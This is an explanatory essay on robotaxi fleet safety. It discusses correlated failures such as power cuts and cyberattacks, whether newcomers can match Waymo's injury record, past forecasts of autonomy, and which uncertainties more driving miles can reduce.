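Ordinary crashes are fairly predictable in a large fleet because they mostly happen independently of one another. All the vehicles in Waymo's June freeway recall had the same fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), but it caused trouble only when an individual car came to a closed lane. By contrast, a power cut or a lost network connection can trigger the same problem in hundreds of cars within minutes.

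Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fleet injures ten people a year in separate crashes. Another has no such crashes but has a 2% chance each year of a disaster that injures 500 people. Both average ten injuries a year. The first fleet's risk is obvious within months, but the second has a 90% chance of going five years without injuring anyone. An insurer that priced the second fleet from its record alone would probably charge far too little.

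Making the second fleet five times larger would provide no more information about how often the disaster happens, but the disaster could injure 2,500 people. Some effects would also last longer. Crews who could clear 50 stopped cars an hour from a city's streets would need ten hours to clear 500 cars and 50 hours to clear 2,500.

Statistical methods can allow for some dependence between failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers cases in which software fails on consecutive miles as well as on isolated ones. But whatever method an insurer uses, it can't estimate the frequency of fleet-wide disasters from a record that contains one or none.

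Some shared causes are easy to foresee. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, who said San Francisco's power cut was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. In the same article, Koopman recommends that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Human drivers also block roads and abandon cars in disasters, so a fair comparison would measure how much robotaxis add to the obstruction.

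A cyberattack is harder to predict because the attacker chooses when and how to strike. Years without a successful attack on a small fleet are weak evidence about a large one, which is a more attractive target. The connection that lets a company update thousands of cars in days could also let an intruder change or disable them. Companies can require cryptographic signatures on updates, release them in stages and hire people to look for weaknesses. These measures reduce the risk, but if those people find nothing, that doesn't show how likely a more determined attacker is to succeed.

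### Whether other companies can match Waymo

Waymo's record shows that a company can run driverless cars with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but not that another company is likely to do so. One reason is that Uber and Cruise left the business after damaging crashes, while Waymo grew partly because it had no similar failure. The largest fleet's record is therefore probably better than a typical newcomer could expect.

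Newcomers can learn from Waymo's recalls, hire its engineers, and add a recorded school-bus incident or flooded street to their own simulations. But they may use different sensors, update their software differently or employ fewer remote staff. After the power cut, the law professor Matthew Wansley told the *New York Times* that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know". A newcomer that copied Waymo's cars but employed too few remote staff could have a much worse record.

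For ordinary injuries, a company could test this prediction fairly quickly. On streets like those in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles. A newcomer as safe as Waymo would have about seven, and the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be roughly a third of the human rate. Tesla has announced enough "autonomous" miles for such a test, but has not said how many had no human supervisor.

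### The record of forecasts

Promises of full autonomy have a poor record. In October 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a safety monitor on board, and the service had little more than 1,300 vehicles in December 2026. In July 2025 Musk said autonomous rides would probably be available to half the American population by the end of that year, but they were not.

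Musk has been more accurate over short periods. For example, Tesla's Austin service opened on the day he had tentatively announced. A company can usually predict when it will launch a small service if the cars are nearly ready, but it is much harder to judge how long the remaining problems will take to solve. Carmakers that promised robotaxis by about 2021 made a similar mistake.

Pessimistic forecasts have been wrong too. When Ford closed Argo AI in 2022, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Four years later, Waymo had thousands of driverless cars. Farley may still be right about profits, but driverless taxis spread faster than Ford's exit implied.

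Researchers also underestimated how quickly a fleet could collect evidence. In 2022, Bishop and colleagues wrote that the difficulties of proving a car's safety by driving "seem insurmountable". RAND had calculated that 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but Waymo can now drive that distance in about 16 months. It is still doubtful that driving can prove a car's safety before launch, but fleets now cover enough miles to compare injuries.

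These forecasts suggest some caution about Waymo's plan for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Its recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. If both recalls included nearly the whole fleet, the fleet grew by about 46% in those 11 months and would have to grow about 4.5-fold in the next 13. Waymo may manage that if its factories and new cities are ready, but anyone predicting the number of crashes in 2027 should allow for a much smaller fleet. Whether the expansion happens on time would not show whether the cars are safe.

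### Which doubts more driving can remove

More driving greatly reduces chance error. If Waymo's serious crashes continued at their present rate, it would have about 11 in its first billion miles. The 95% interval for its reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would then narrow from 85% to 99% to about 91% to 97%. At 20 million miles a week, five times its recent pace, Waymo would drive the remaining 730 million miles in about eight months.

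More driving also reduces doubts about unusual situations, but only if the cars encounter them. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would provide almost no evidence about snow, while far fewer miles on snowy Denver streets could be very useful. A company that wants to predict how safe its cars will be in new conditions should therefore report the miles driven in those conditions separately.

| Source of doubt | How much more driving helps | What else would help |
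|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in ordinary crashes | A great deal | Consistent crash and mileage reports |
| New roads or weather | A great deal, if the miles are there | Simulation and limited early service |
| A software update | Only miles with the new version help directly | Staged releases and tests against old incidents |
| Earthquakes and network failures | Little | Drills and backup systems |
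| Cyberattacks | Very little | Security tests and ways to isolate cars |
| Another company's cars | Only that company's miles help directly | Outside tests and mileage reports |
| Future staffing and management | Little | Audits and minimum staffing rules |

Staffing and management can change faster than the other factors. If Waymo made its fleet five times larger but only doubled its remote staff, each agent would be responsible for 2.5 times as many cars. The company might cope on ordinary days because better software needed less help, and its crash rate might stay low for months. The next citywide power cut would be much harder to handle, because many cars could need help at once.
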